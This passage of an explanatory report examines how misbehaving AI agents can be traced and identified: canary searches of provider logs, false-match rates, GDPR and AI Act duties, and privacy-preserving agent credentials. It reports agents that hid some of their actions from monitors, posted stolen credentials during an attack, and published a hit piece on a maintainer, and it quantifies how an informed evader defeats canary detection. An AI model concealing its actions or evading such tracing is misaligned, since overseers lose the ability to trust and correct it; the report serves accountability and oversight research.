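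The rates would probably be different in real use. One small model wrote all the conversations, and real customers may express the same properties less clearly. With only 150 unmarked cyber sessions, a single extra false match raises the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers ran no test with equal lengths, so some of the success may come from giving the classifier more text. The web test scored one page at a time, but an agent may read dozens in a session, which would give the chosen properties more chances to turn up by accident.

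### What evasion costs

If an evader knows the list, the method works well for web pages but badly for conversations. A web page tends to show its purpose in many places, while a short conversation may show a property only once.

Chocron and colleagues respond that evasion damages the agent. They choose properties that the agent needs to do its job, so removing them also removes useful information. In a separate test on conversations with nine canaries, the informed evader reduced the share found from 100 to 84.7 percent, but its messages more than doubled in length and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. For the cyber agent, evasion reduced the share of challenges solved from 39 to 17 percent with six canaries, and from 31 to 9 percent with seven. The agent solved 46 percent with no canaries, so the planted material itself may have made the challenges harder.

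This damage comes from runs with more canaries than those in the table, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, so we don't know how much damage an evader had to tolerate to reduce the 96.4 percent for conversations to 19.2 percent. A scammer might accept some garbled names for that reduction.

An evader who also knows *k* and *m*, but not which properties the authority picked, can avoid every match, though the drawback is much clearer in this case. In the strictest settings reported, the evader had to give up 84.0 percent of ordinary conversations, 45.9 percent of ordinary web pages or 42.7 percent of ordinary cyber sessions. Losses that large would ruin most businesses, but an attacker with one valuable target might accept them.

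### How many innocent sessions match

A false-match rate of a few percent is a problem because the provider has to search so many sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active during the window and one of them is the agent the airline reported. The table shows how many of the others would match by mistake.

| Setting | Rule | Right session found | False-match rate | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
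| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | About 200 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | About 230 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | About 1,500 |
| Cyber sessions | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | About 1,800 |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | About 3,600 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 10,600 |

Even in the first row, a session on the list has only about one chance in 250 of being the right one, and there is a 21 percent chance that the right one isn't on the list. To expect no more than one innocent match, the provider would need a false-match rate of 0.001 percent, 200 times lower than the lowest rate in the table.

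The authority also sends its request to several providers, and each will return a list of matches that includes innocent people. If the agent uses a provider that doesn't participate, or a model running on the deployer's own machines, everyone on the lists is innocent.

Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for staff to review, like alerts from intrusion-detection software. It narrows the search but doesn't identify a culprit. A smaller window would help, since one with 1,000 active sessions would produce about two innocent matches at the 0.20 percent rate. A second round with a new secret set of properties would also help. If the two rounds were independent, only 0.4 innocent sessions in 100,000 would match both times, and the right session would have about a 62 percent chance of matching both times. But the rounds would not be fully independent, because a long and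 varied session is more likely to match any set. The authority would also have to reach the same session twice.

This problem barely affects exact-text canaries, because a long random code is unlikely to appear by chance. If a deployer has merely misconfigured an agent and isn't filtering its input, one code may be enough to find the session.

### Agents and logs that a search can't reach

The protocol doesn't cover agents whose deployers run the model themselves, because no outside company has logs of the calls. Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals use hosted models because they are more capable and convenient. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into the systems of Mexican government bodies.

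These cases show that some serious attackers accept the risk of using a hosted model, perhaps because no provider has yet offered this kind of search. If tracing became routine, more of them would have a reason to switch to models they can run themselves. Suitable models are available. Hugging Face used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its own machines after commercial providers' safeguards had blocked its requests. The protocol also covers agents whose deployers rent downloadable models from hosting companies, but the authority would have more companies to ask.

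The provider must also still have the logs when the request arrives. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs for a limited time, but don't say how long that should be. An exact-text search needs only the logged input, but searching for meaning with activations needs data that the provider would keep for a shorter time, so the authority would have to ask sooner. A victim may take months to notice. The startup that OpenAI's agents tried to use in June found out in September, when a provider with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the logs.

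A victim who reports late may also be unable to say when the agent called, which widens the search. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity without a narrow time window. It had notified dozens of outside organisations by 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The total later passed 100, and OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI expected the work to take months. By contrast, Chocron and colleagues' search covers only the sessions active at one moment. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of documents, but they timed it on at most 13,000, far fewer than a large provider would have to search.

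### Who may ask

Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests only from authorities that have proved who they are and have a legitimate reason. The provider would limit the number of requests, record them for later audit, and keep them secret from the deployer. Someone still has to decide who qualifies. A small website with a troublesome agent might wait weeks for help if only the police could ask. But letting any company ask would make the system easy to abuse, because a canary on a web page can reveal which accounts' agents have read that page. For example, an official could put a canary on a page about a protest and claim to be investigating spam.

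The protocol also assumes that the provider searches honestly, and Chocron and colleagues leave dishonest providers out of scope. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and model provider of the agents, so a canary would have worked only if OpenAI had searched the records of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July, one day after making the connection. But a company that wanted to hide its part could report that it had found no match, and the protocol gives the authority no way to check.

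### When the search finds the wrong account

A correct match can still lead to an innocent person. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key that METR used to run public models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. If the attackers had run a harmful agent with that key, a search of the provider's logs would have returned METR's account. Similarly, if an attacker takes over an agent by prompt injection, the search returns the account of the deployer, who has to stop the agent but didn't intend the harm.

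An exact-text match proves only that the text reached a particular session. Other agents may read the same public page within a few minutes, and agents can pass text to one another. For example, OpenAI's agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on a message board that about 1,200 agents used. About 500 of those agents never joined the attack, but a search for one of the credentials could have matched some of them.

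A provider's log also may not show what an agent did. The provider sees the command the model wrote, but the agent's software runs it elsewhere. METR found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. An investigator should therefore compare the provider's log with the service's own records before concluding that a session caused the harm.

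Chocron and colleagues want the provider to review each match through its abuse or legal process before acting, and to set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more damage. Asking the travel agency to check one session does little harm, even if the match is false. Suspending the agency's account would cut off the assistant for Ruth and all the agency's other customers. With 200 innocent sessions on a list, a provider that suspended accounts before investigating could do far more harm than the fake reservations.

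## Telling people that an agent wants their data

A model provider or service can search its logs to trace an agent, but the people whose data the agent handled usually have no logs. Ruth's father, for example, has no reason to ask what an agent did with his date of birth.

How much someone can find out depends on their position. Account holders have usually approved something and can often look up which apps they have connected. People whose details are stored in someone else's account, such as contacts, patients or employees, have not approved anything. A stranger contacted by an agent at least gets a message, but may not be able to tell who is behind it.

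In the European Union, most of what these people can demand comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept very similar rules. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data directly from people must tell them who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it, at least by category. Under Article 14, a controller that gets the data elsewhere owes them similar information and must also name the source. It generally has up to a month to do this, but if it uses the data to contact them, it must tell them by the first message. Article 15 lets people ask a controller for a copy of their data and who receives it. The GDPR exempts anyone acting for purely personal or household reasons.

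### What the account holder can see

An OAuth consent screen lists the kinds of access an agent wants, but not what the agent will do with that access. An agent may take information from a device, a screenshot or another tool and pass it to other agents, and the sources and recipients can change every time it runs. In a call for evidence that opened on 8 October 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) questioned whether one general explanation before the task begins is enough, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO suggested that further notices and approval steps might be necessary even though they add friction. Because users may tire of repeated prompts, a short record that they can read afterwards may work better for low-risk steps.

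Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, expects organisations to have such records. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, the agency points out that an agent's logs show which personal data the agent consulted. Organisations must design both the logs and the agent's memory so that they can answer people's requests about their data. That is easier if the memory stores each case separately.

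The AEPD also warns that an agent may give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, for example to get access to a news site. The user then has a relationship with a company they have never heard of, and would have to read the agent's log to find out whom to ask about their data.

The account holder is also not always the person who set up the agent. If Tom had connected the household assistant using Sarah's login, only he would have seen the consent screen.

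### People in someone else's account

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026 raises the case of people who write to someone whose email or direct messages an agent can read. They are likely to have no idea that the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained this way, and the commission says they have now committed not to. But the statement deals mainly with training and doesn't explain how the correspondents should learn that an agent is reading what they write.

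In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its early thinking on agents from January 2026, the ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights. The ICO says the duty to be open applies even if the organisation has no direct relationship with them.

That duty has large gaps when a private individual uses the agent. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives the example of an agent that goes through someone's contacts to send invitations to an event. The host is probably exempt from the GDPR as a private person. The company running the agent isn't exempt, but it may argue that it only follows the host's instructions and is therefore a processor, which has no duty of its own to notify the guests. Even a controller can rely on an exception in Article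 14 if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. It must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information, but guests would find it only if they knew which company's website to read.

An employer or a hospital that uses an agent can't claim the household exemption. The AEPD says that if the agent brings in new recipients, the organisation must tell people who those recipients are. For example, an organisation that sends personal data to another company's language model must inform the staff who use the agent and the people the data describes.

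An agent can also collect data about people who have nothing to do with its task. In one of the AEPD's examples, somebody needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list would answer the question but also give the organisation every other guest's details. Asking the organiser about that one employee would avoid this. A person doing the job would face the same choice, but an agent may make it without anyone noticing.

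Even people who know whom to ask may get a poor answer. The ICO imagines a lettings company whose agent assesses a potential tenant using incorrect information. If the agent drew on many data sets and made its own inferences, the company might struggle to find the original error, let alone correct everything that followed from it.

The rules may still change. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that would ease some duties to inform people in low-risk situations, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

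### Ruth's agent asks for her father's medical record

Suppose Ruth's father comes home from the hospital, and Ruth asks an AI assistant to fetch his discharge letter and list of medicines. If the assistant uses his password for the hospital's website, the log will show that he read his own letter. If he then asked the hospital who had seen his record, the answer would leave out Ruth and the assistant. The hospital therefore needs to give relatives their own access, with a token that identifies both the relative and the assistant.

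Recording the agent's identifier is not enough, because under the GDPR a recipient is a person or organisation that receives the data, and the ICO says that agents are not legal entities. An entry reading "released to session 7f41c9" would name no recipient. Ruth is a recipient. The company that runs the assistant is also one, and the model provider probably is too, because the letter passes through both companies' machines.

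The quality of the log also affects the father's legal rights. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask who received their data are entitled to the recipients' names. A controller may give only categories of recipients if it can't identify them individually or if the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. A hospital that never recorded Ruth's name might therefore only be able to tell him that his data went to "relatives".

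The table shows a log entry that would let the hospital give him a useful answer.

| Item | Hospital's log | What Ruth's father sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time and route | 1 December 2026, 09:12, relatives' access service | The same |
| Documents | Discharge letter and medicines released, blood tests refused | The same |
| Principal | Ruth, with a note of how the hospital checked her identity | "Your daughter Ruth" |
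| Companies | The assistant's deployer and its model provider | The same |
| Agent | Session identifier and software version | "An AI assistant", with the identifier on request |
| Authority | His permission of 1 October, covering letters and medicines until 31 March | The same, with a way to withdraw it |
| Reason given | Planning his care at home | Usually the same |
| Decision | The rule or the employee that allowed the release | Whether software or a member of staff decided |

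The last row leaves out the employee's name because of another 2023 ruling, in a case where staff at a Finnish bank had looked at a customer's data. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not normally the names of employees acting on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. The same reasoning would probably apply if a nurse used the hospital's own agent to read the father's record. The AEPD adds that a justified request for access could also cover the instructions a person types into an agent.

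The father also needs to know that there is something to ask about. The hospital could send him a short message on the day:

> An AI assistant acting for your daughter Ruth received your discharge letter and list of medicines this morning. You gave her permission on 1 October. You can see the details or withdraw your permission here.

The GDPR doesn't require a message for each release. The hospital can describe likely recipients in its general privacy notice and wait for him to ask. But a message on the day of a release could let him report an impostor before the agent requested more data. If Ruth manages his email, the message will reach her or her assistant, so he should be able to choose another address or have it sent by post.

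The company behind the assistant may owe him a separate notice. If the company uses his letter for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it is a controller and Article 14 applies. It would also need a specific legal ground for using health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information.

### When the hospital should hold back a name

The father should normally learn Ruth's name, because he can't judge whether the release was proper without it. But the hospital should verify the name first. If an unknown agent claimed to act for Ruth and the hospital refused it, the hospital could accuse her of something an impostor did by telling him "Ruth tried to get your records." The log should keep claimed names apart from verified ones, and if the name is unverified, the message should say that somebody used it.

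Sometimes the reason for a request is more sensitive than the requester's name. Suppose the father's sister asks for part of his record because her doctor suspects she has an inherited disease. Telling him why she asked would reveal private information about her health. The hospital could tell him that she received the document without saying why she asked for it.

In a few cases even disclosing the name could put someone in danger, for instance if a relative who had reported the patient as violent sought the record for a social worker. The GDPR limits the right of access to protect the rights of other people, and it lets national law restrict access for the same reason. A member of staff, not software, should decide whether to withhold the name, and the name should stay in the log so that a regulator or a court can review the decision.

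### A maintainer who could not find the operator

People an agent contacts may know that they are dealing with software but not who is responsible for it. This happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He closed a code contribution from an account named "crabby-rathbun" on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because the project required contributions to come from people. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent had searched his earlier contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

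Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, concluded that the agent was running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, partly because the account's profile contained a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. But anyone can run an open-source program, so this didn't identify the operator. The Decoder reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that no one had claimed responsibility. Without hearing from the operator, Shambaugh couldn't know whether somebody had told the agent to write the post. The operator eventually came forward, according to the title of a later post by Shambaugh listed in the AI Incident Database.

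If Shambaugh had relied on the GDPR, he could have demanded to know what data the operator held about him and where it came from. The household exemption would probably not have protected the operator, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that it doesn't cover publishing personal data to the whole internet. But he didn't know who the operator was, so he would have had nobody to send the demand to. GitHub may have had an email address for the account and a model provider may have had logs, but a private person usually needs a court's help to get a name from either.

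### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The EU has a separate rule for people who deal with an AI directly. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required a system's "provider", here the developer that markets the agent under its own name, to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

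The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule as requiring that people get the information by the first interaction at the latest. It isn't enough to put it in the terms and conditions, call the software an "assistant", or add a marking that only machines can read. A signed web request like those described in the Web Bot Auth draft would therefore not satisfy the rule on its own. If developers can't predict whether their agent will interact with people, they must design it to identify itself as an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

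If Ruth's assistant phoned the hospital's records office, Article 50 would require it to tell the clerk that it was an AI. It wouldn't have to if it sent the same request to the hospital's software, because the Commission says the rule doesn't cover background calls between machines. Her father would learn nothing in either case, because he isn't part of the exchange. The Commission also says that Article 50 doesn't change the GDPR's duties to inform people.

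Article 50(1) explicitly requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI, which Shambaugh already knew. The Commission's guidelines say agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", which would have answered his question. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' general description of the notice mentions only the system's artificial nature, and their sample wording, "You are interacting with an AI system", does not identify the principal. A developer that left out the principal could argue that the Act does not require that information.

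An agent could give a false name, though the Commission suggests that people could check it using credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets. The duty to notify people falls on developers, including open-source ones, so the law would be hard to enforce against someone who removed the notice from a copy of an open-source agent running at home.

Naming the principal can also disclose too much. Suppose the hospital's own agent phones Ruth's father about an appointment with a cancer specialist, and a neighbour answers. If the agent followed the Commission's reading literally, it would name the hospital at the start of the call, and the neighbour would learn that Ruth's father is a patient there. It would be better for the agent to say that it is an AI, check who is on the line, and name the hospital only to Ruth's father.

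US law can be narrower still. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot, without naming themselves. The law wouldn't have covered the post about Shambaugh, which wasn't selling anything or seeking votes. New York's newer law on companion chatbots wouldn't have helped him either. From 1 January 2027, it bars operators from offering minors chatbots that suggest they are human, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

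## Privacy, tracking and exclusion

An agent that identifies itself to every service also reveals something about its user. Ruth might use one assistant to book flights, order her father's medicines, find a divorce lawyer and read the news. If the assistant has to show the same ID each time, someone could link all these activities.

### Following Ruth from site to site

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and gets back on the next visit. A site can read only its own cookies, so advertisers tracked people across the web by placing theirs on pages of many different sites. Privacy-minded browsers have been working to block this kind of tracking for the last decade, according to Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox. Giving each agent a single ID would bring it back in a stronger form, because every service would receive the same string without any advertiser's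 help. A pharmacy and a law firm could compare their logs and find a shared customer without knowing her name. If one of them learned her name from a payment card, the other could learn it too.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues compare these IDs to cookies. Outsiders can track Ruth by recording where her assistant's ID turns up, even if the ID contains nothing about her. The times and details in an incident report might be enough to identify her. Using a new ID for each session limits the tracking, but an assistant that ran for months under one ID would reveal a lot about her preferences. Chan and colleagues expect people to exploit this. An advertiser that recognised the assistant could write text to steer it towards a product, and a political campaign could try to influence Ruth's vote through it.

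Web Bot Auth reduces this risk only partly. Meunier and Major advise signers to avoid long-lived key identifiers and not to sign information that would link activity across contexts. But changing the key doesn't prevent tracking, because the signer's URL stays the same. This hardly matters while Ruth is one of the travel agency's many customers. If she ran the assistant on her own laptop and published its key on her own domain, the URL would identify her almost as well as her name. Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for agents meant to stay anonymous, but that advice is adequate only while services also accept unsigned requests.

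### Registers, stolen databases and government demands

If every service asked a central register whether an ID was valid, the register's operator would see all of Ruth's transactions, while each service would see only her transactions with it. Web Bot Auth avoids this when services check signatures themselves, but many sites leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which can then see signed requests to all the sites it protects.

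To act on complaints, the deployer needs a table linking IDs to customer accounts. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a table and that overreaching governments could force deployers to reveal their users. A government that wanted to know who had been reading a banned newspaper could take the IDs from the newspaper's visitor log and match them to names using the deployers' tables. Governments can already ask internet providers who was using an IP address, but an ID would be more precise because it distinguishes people who share a connection and stays the same when they change networks.

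### Ranking and refusal

If IDs carried information about users, services could rank those users. Chan and colleagues expect services to want any information that correlates with fraud, even if something else explains the correlation. They compare this to software for detecting toxic comments, which can be biased against African American English. Refusing to serve people because of such information could be unjust even if it did reveal a cause of fraud.

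People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue an ID. Services that required an ID could shut them out or force them to use a deployer, which would then receive data they had kept to themselves. Chan and colleagues also foresee agents with IDs dealing mainly with one another. Users might then have to accept the drawbacks of IDs to take part.

Some services would refuse agents because the agents work against the service's interests. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early proposal to the IETF, gives three examples: a government site blocking software that tracks law enforcement, a housing site blocking a check for discrimination, and a shop blocking price comparison.

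### What the civil-liberties briefs say

In one such dispute, Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity appealed, and in April 2026 two groups of organisations filed briefs in the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla and three other organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

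Both groups' briefs are about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986. They argue that a site owner shouldn't be able to use this law to block the tools people choose for visiting a site. EFF fears that such a veto could extend to password managers and screen readers. Neither group takes a position on whether agents should identify themselves, so the briefs are not evidence that either one opposes agent IDs.

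The briefs still matter for identification, because a site has to recognise a tool before it can refuse it. EFF describes a study in which researchers used automated browsers to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. They might have answered differently if each inquiry had been labelled as part of a study. The ACLU describes researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test housing and job sites for discrimination. Those tests would reveal little if the sites could recognise the testers.

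The ACLU also cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them. The survey was about lawsuits, but an ID that named the researcher would make it easier to find whom to sue. EFF cites an estimate that hindering airfare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year.

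Most of these examples involve reading pages or testing how a platform behaves. The case against identification is weaker when an agent spends money or phones people, since the other party can lose something directly. Chan and colleagues would therefore try IDs first for large payments and contact with humans.

### A different pseudonym for each service

Most replies to these objections accept that the service needs some information about the agent, but try to give it something less identifying than a name. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that a system can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. In a system that is both decentralised and anonymous, a client that a site has blocked can come back as a new one.

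One solution is for the travel agency to give each service a different number for Ruth. It would keep a secret for each customer and compute each number from that secret and the service's domain name with a one-way function. The airline would always receive 83f1 and the hotel would always receive c07a, and neither could work out the other's number. This fits the view of W3C, the web's main standards body, that people should be able to present different identities in different contexts.

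The airline still learns that 83f1 has returned, and it can limit or ban that customer. It can't use the number to match its records with the hotel's, but the two companies could use Ruth's email address or payment card. Ruth has to trust the agency, which can compute all her numbers. Accountability suffers mainly because the airline can't warn the hotel about a customer it has banned. The agency can still trace complaints from both companies to the same account. But if Ruth ran the assistant herself, she could create a new secret after every ban.

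### Selective disclosure and its traces

Selective disclosure can hide some fields of Ruth's ID, but by itself it doesn't stop tracking. In one common method, the issuer computes a hash of each field, mixed with a random number to prevent guessing, and signs the list of hashes. Ruth's software sends the signed list along with the fields she wants to reveal, and the airline can check those fields against their hashes. But the signature is the same wherever she uses the ID, so services can match it to track her, as they would with a cookie. In *OpenAC*, Eagen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in credentials made up of individually signed statements.

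The issuer can instead give Ruth many copies, each with a new signature, and her software can use each copy once. The airline and the hotel then can't match the signatures. The issuer could still recognise a copy if a service sent it back, so Ruth has to trust the issuer not to help services track her. This also means the issuer can identify the holder after a fraud, so the method loses little accountability.

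### Proving that someone has vouched for the agent

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rescorla and Barnes use one to let an agent show that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is:

1. The agent's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets operators under its own policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a $100 fee.
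2. The anchor signs an endorsement, which the agent can use at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to the airline, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement. The proof includes a tag that depends on the endorsement, the airline's domain and the current time period. If the agent tries to register twice in the same period, the tag will be the same and the airline will notice.
4. The airline gives the agent a credential with a usage limit. The agent shows the credential on later requests, which the airline can't link to one another.

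The zero-knowledge proof takes much more computing than the credential, so the agent makes the proof only once per site in each period. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies one kind of credential that works a fixed number of times.

The airline learns which anchor vouched for the agent and that it hasn't seen this endorsement before in the current period. It can limit each agent's requests, but it can't ban a particular agent or reconstruct what it did. Rescorla and Barnes designed it this way to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. They acknowledge that agents visiting different sites could pool their limits, that a bot could collect several credentials if registration is cheap, and that attacks with stolen passwords would be harder to detect.

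The airline has to trust the anchors to vet operators, and the operator has to trust the system to treat everyone alike. Otherwise, a site that ran its own anchor could give each user a different key and use it to recognise them. Rescorla and Barnes suggest public checks that would detect this, but warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a related project, would cover people's browsers as well as agents. Under Mozilla's plan, Ruth's agent could carry credentials her browser had obtained, perhaps because she has a long-standing account with a site that vouches for its users. The agent's operator could also vouch for it. Each credential contains a hidden counter, which the site can raise after good behaviour and lower after bad behaviour without learning its value. The site can also stop the agent from reusing a credential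 by refusing to return an updated one. Under Schlesinger's *MoLE Architecture* (2026), a draft protocol for such credentials, the site learns only that an anchor it trusts has vouched, not which one.

This is enough for controlling a flood of fare searches, but not for handling an agent's request for medical records. If the hospital accepted an anonymous credential, it could not tell Ruth's father from its log who had seen his letter. Protecting the user's privacy would then deprive the data subject of information he needs.

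### Proving that a unique person stands behind the agent

A service may only want to know that a real person is behind an agent, and that the same person isn't running ten thousand others. An enrolment body could check each person once, using identity documents or a biometric scan, and register a secret stored on that person's phone. The phone could then prove in zero knowledge that its secret is on the register, and compute a separate tag for each service, much as in step 3.

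The airline learns that one enrolled person is behind the request and, if the tag never changes, can recognise that person next time. It doesn't learn who she is or whether she knows what the agent is doing, and she may have rented out her proof. Chan and colleagues point out that proof of personhood identifies a unique human but not an AI system. The airline therefore couldn't tell which of Ruth's sessions was misbehaving or which company to contact. Everyone also has to trust the enrolment body not to register invented people and to protect the documents or scans. People without papers or a suitable phone might be unable to enrol, so this method could exclude people in the way critics of agent IDs fear.

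### Holding the name until a court asks for it

If the agency held Ruth's verified name and released it only under a legal order, the airline would learn that somebody can be found if necessary. (The model provider's logs can serve a similar purpose, since a search of them may lead to an account.)

Cryptography can reduce the airline's dependence on the agency. Ruth's software could encrypt her name so that only an independent escrow body could read it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches a valid credential. The escrow body could also divide its decryption key among several organisations, so that none could read the name alone.

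Ruth still has to trust whoever holds her name, and the courts and governments that can order them to disclose it. Splitting the key among organisations in different countries would make it harder for one government to force disclosure, but would also slow legitimate investigations. The airline could wait weeks for a name, and few courts would order its release over junk fare searches.

The table compares what the airline could do about one troublesome customer under each design.

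| Design | Limit the customer's requests | Ban the customer | Match the customer with the hotel's records | Get a name after a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ID everywhere | Yes | Until the customer gets a new ID | Yes | If someone has linked the ID to a person |
| Pseudonym from the agency | Yes | Yes | Not from the pseudonym | From the agency |
| Selective disclosure with one signed copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the issuer, if it checked |
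| Anonymous credential | Yes | At most until the customer gets a new credential | No | No |
| Proof of a unique human | Yes | Yes, if the tag never changes | No | No |
| Pseudonym with the name in escrow | Yes | Yes | Not from the pseudonym | With a legal order |

### Who decides which agents count as legitimate

Most of these designs depend on someone to vouch for the agent, and a few companies are well placed to decide whose vouching is accepted. Cloudflare helped write the Web Bot Auth draft and keeps its own list of signed agents. It is also developing PACT with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Sites could refuse a small developer's agent or an archive's crawler even if it follows every technical rule.

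Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone's approval, and each site decides how to treat a signature. But a site that leaves this decision to its security company adopts that company's list, so the company's default settings may matter more than the open protocol.

Device attestation, in which hardware makers prove to websites what software a device is running, would give even more power to a few companies. Google abandoned one such proposal, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, keep a user's visits from being linked but depend on Apple controlling the device. Mozilla objects that presenting a token reveals to the site that the user is locked into Apple's rules about acceptable software.

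Cloudflare acknowledges that a system for proving one thing can later be used to demand proof of another. A token that now shows someone solved a puzzle could later show that they have an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare proposes judging new methods by whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. It says development should stop if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal. This test would protect people who run their own agents, but nothing obliges Cloudflare or its partners to apply it.

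PACT lets each site choose who checks its credentials, and lets each checker choose its anchors. However, a checker can't tell which anchor vouched for a newcomer, so it has to give all newcomers the same initial allowance, in practice one low enough for the weakest anchor. This gives checkers a reason to accept fewer anchors, since dropping the weakest would let them give everyone else more. Mozilla warns that sites with too little information about anchors will choose conservatively and could create new gatekeepers. It proposes that users' software submit encrypted reports, which several servers would combine into an abuse score for each anchor without revealing any individual's anchor. Many details of PACT, including its security, still need work.

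Chan and colleagues suggest a remedy modelled on website certificates, which browsers need to set up encrypted connections. Browsers warn people about sites without a valid certificate, which could have shut out small sites that couldn't afford one. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issues certificates free and automatically once software on the server shows that it controls the domain, so nobody has to decide whether the site deserves one. A similar service could issue IDs through the programs that people use to run their own agents.

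That would make it easy to get an ID, but services might still refuse the agent. A website's certificate only has to prove that the browser has reached the right domain, because the visitor has already chosen the site. A service dealing with a stranger's agent also wants to know that the agent won't return under thousands of names, which free automatic IDs would make easy. An anchor can prevent this by charging a fee or accepting only registered companies, but that excludes people who can't pay or don't have a company.

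Certificate authorities also work under common rules and record the certificates they issue in public logs, so they can face consequences for breaking the rules. Cloudflare says nothing equivalent exists for the client side. Without such a system, people who run their own agents depend on services to follow Chan and colleagues' recommendation to keep admitting agents without IDs, with stricter limits on their requests if necessary.

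## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

The Amazon case in which the civil-liberties groups filed briefs produced the first US federal appeals court ruling on who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. The dispute began because a company chose not to identify its agent.

### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find batteries on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for the next step. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks this fact decided the appeal.

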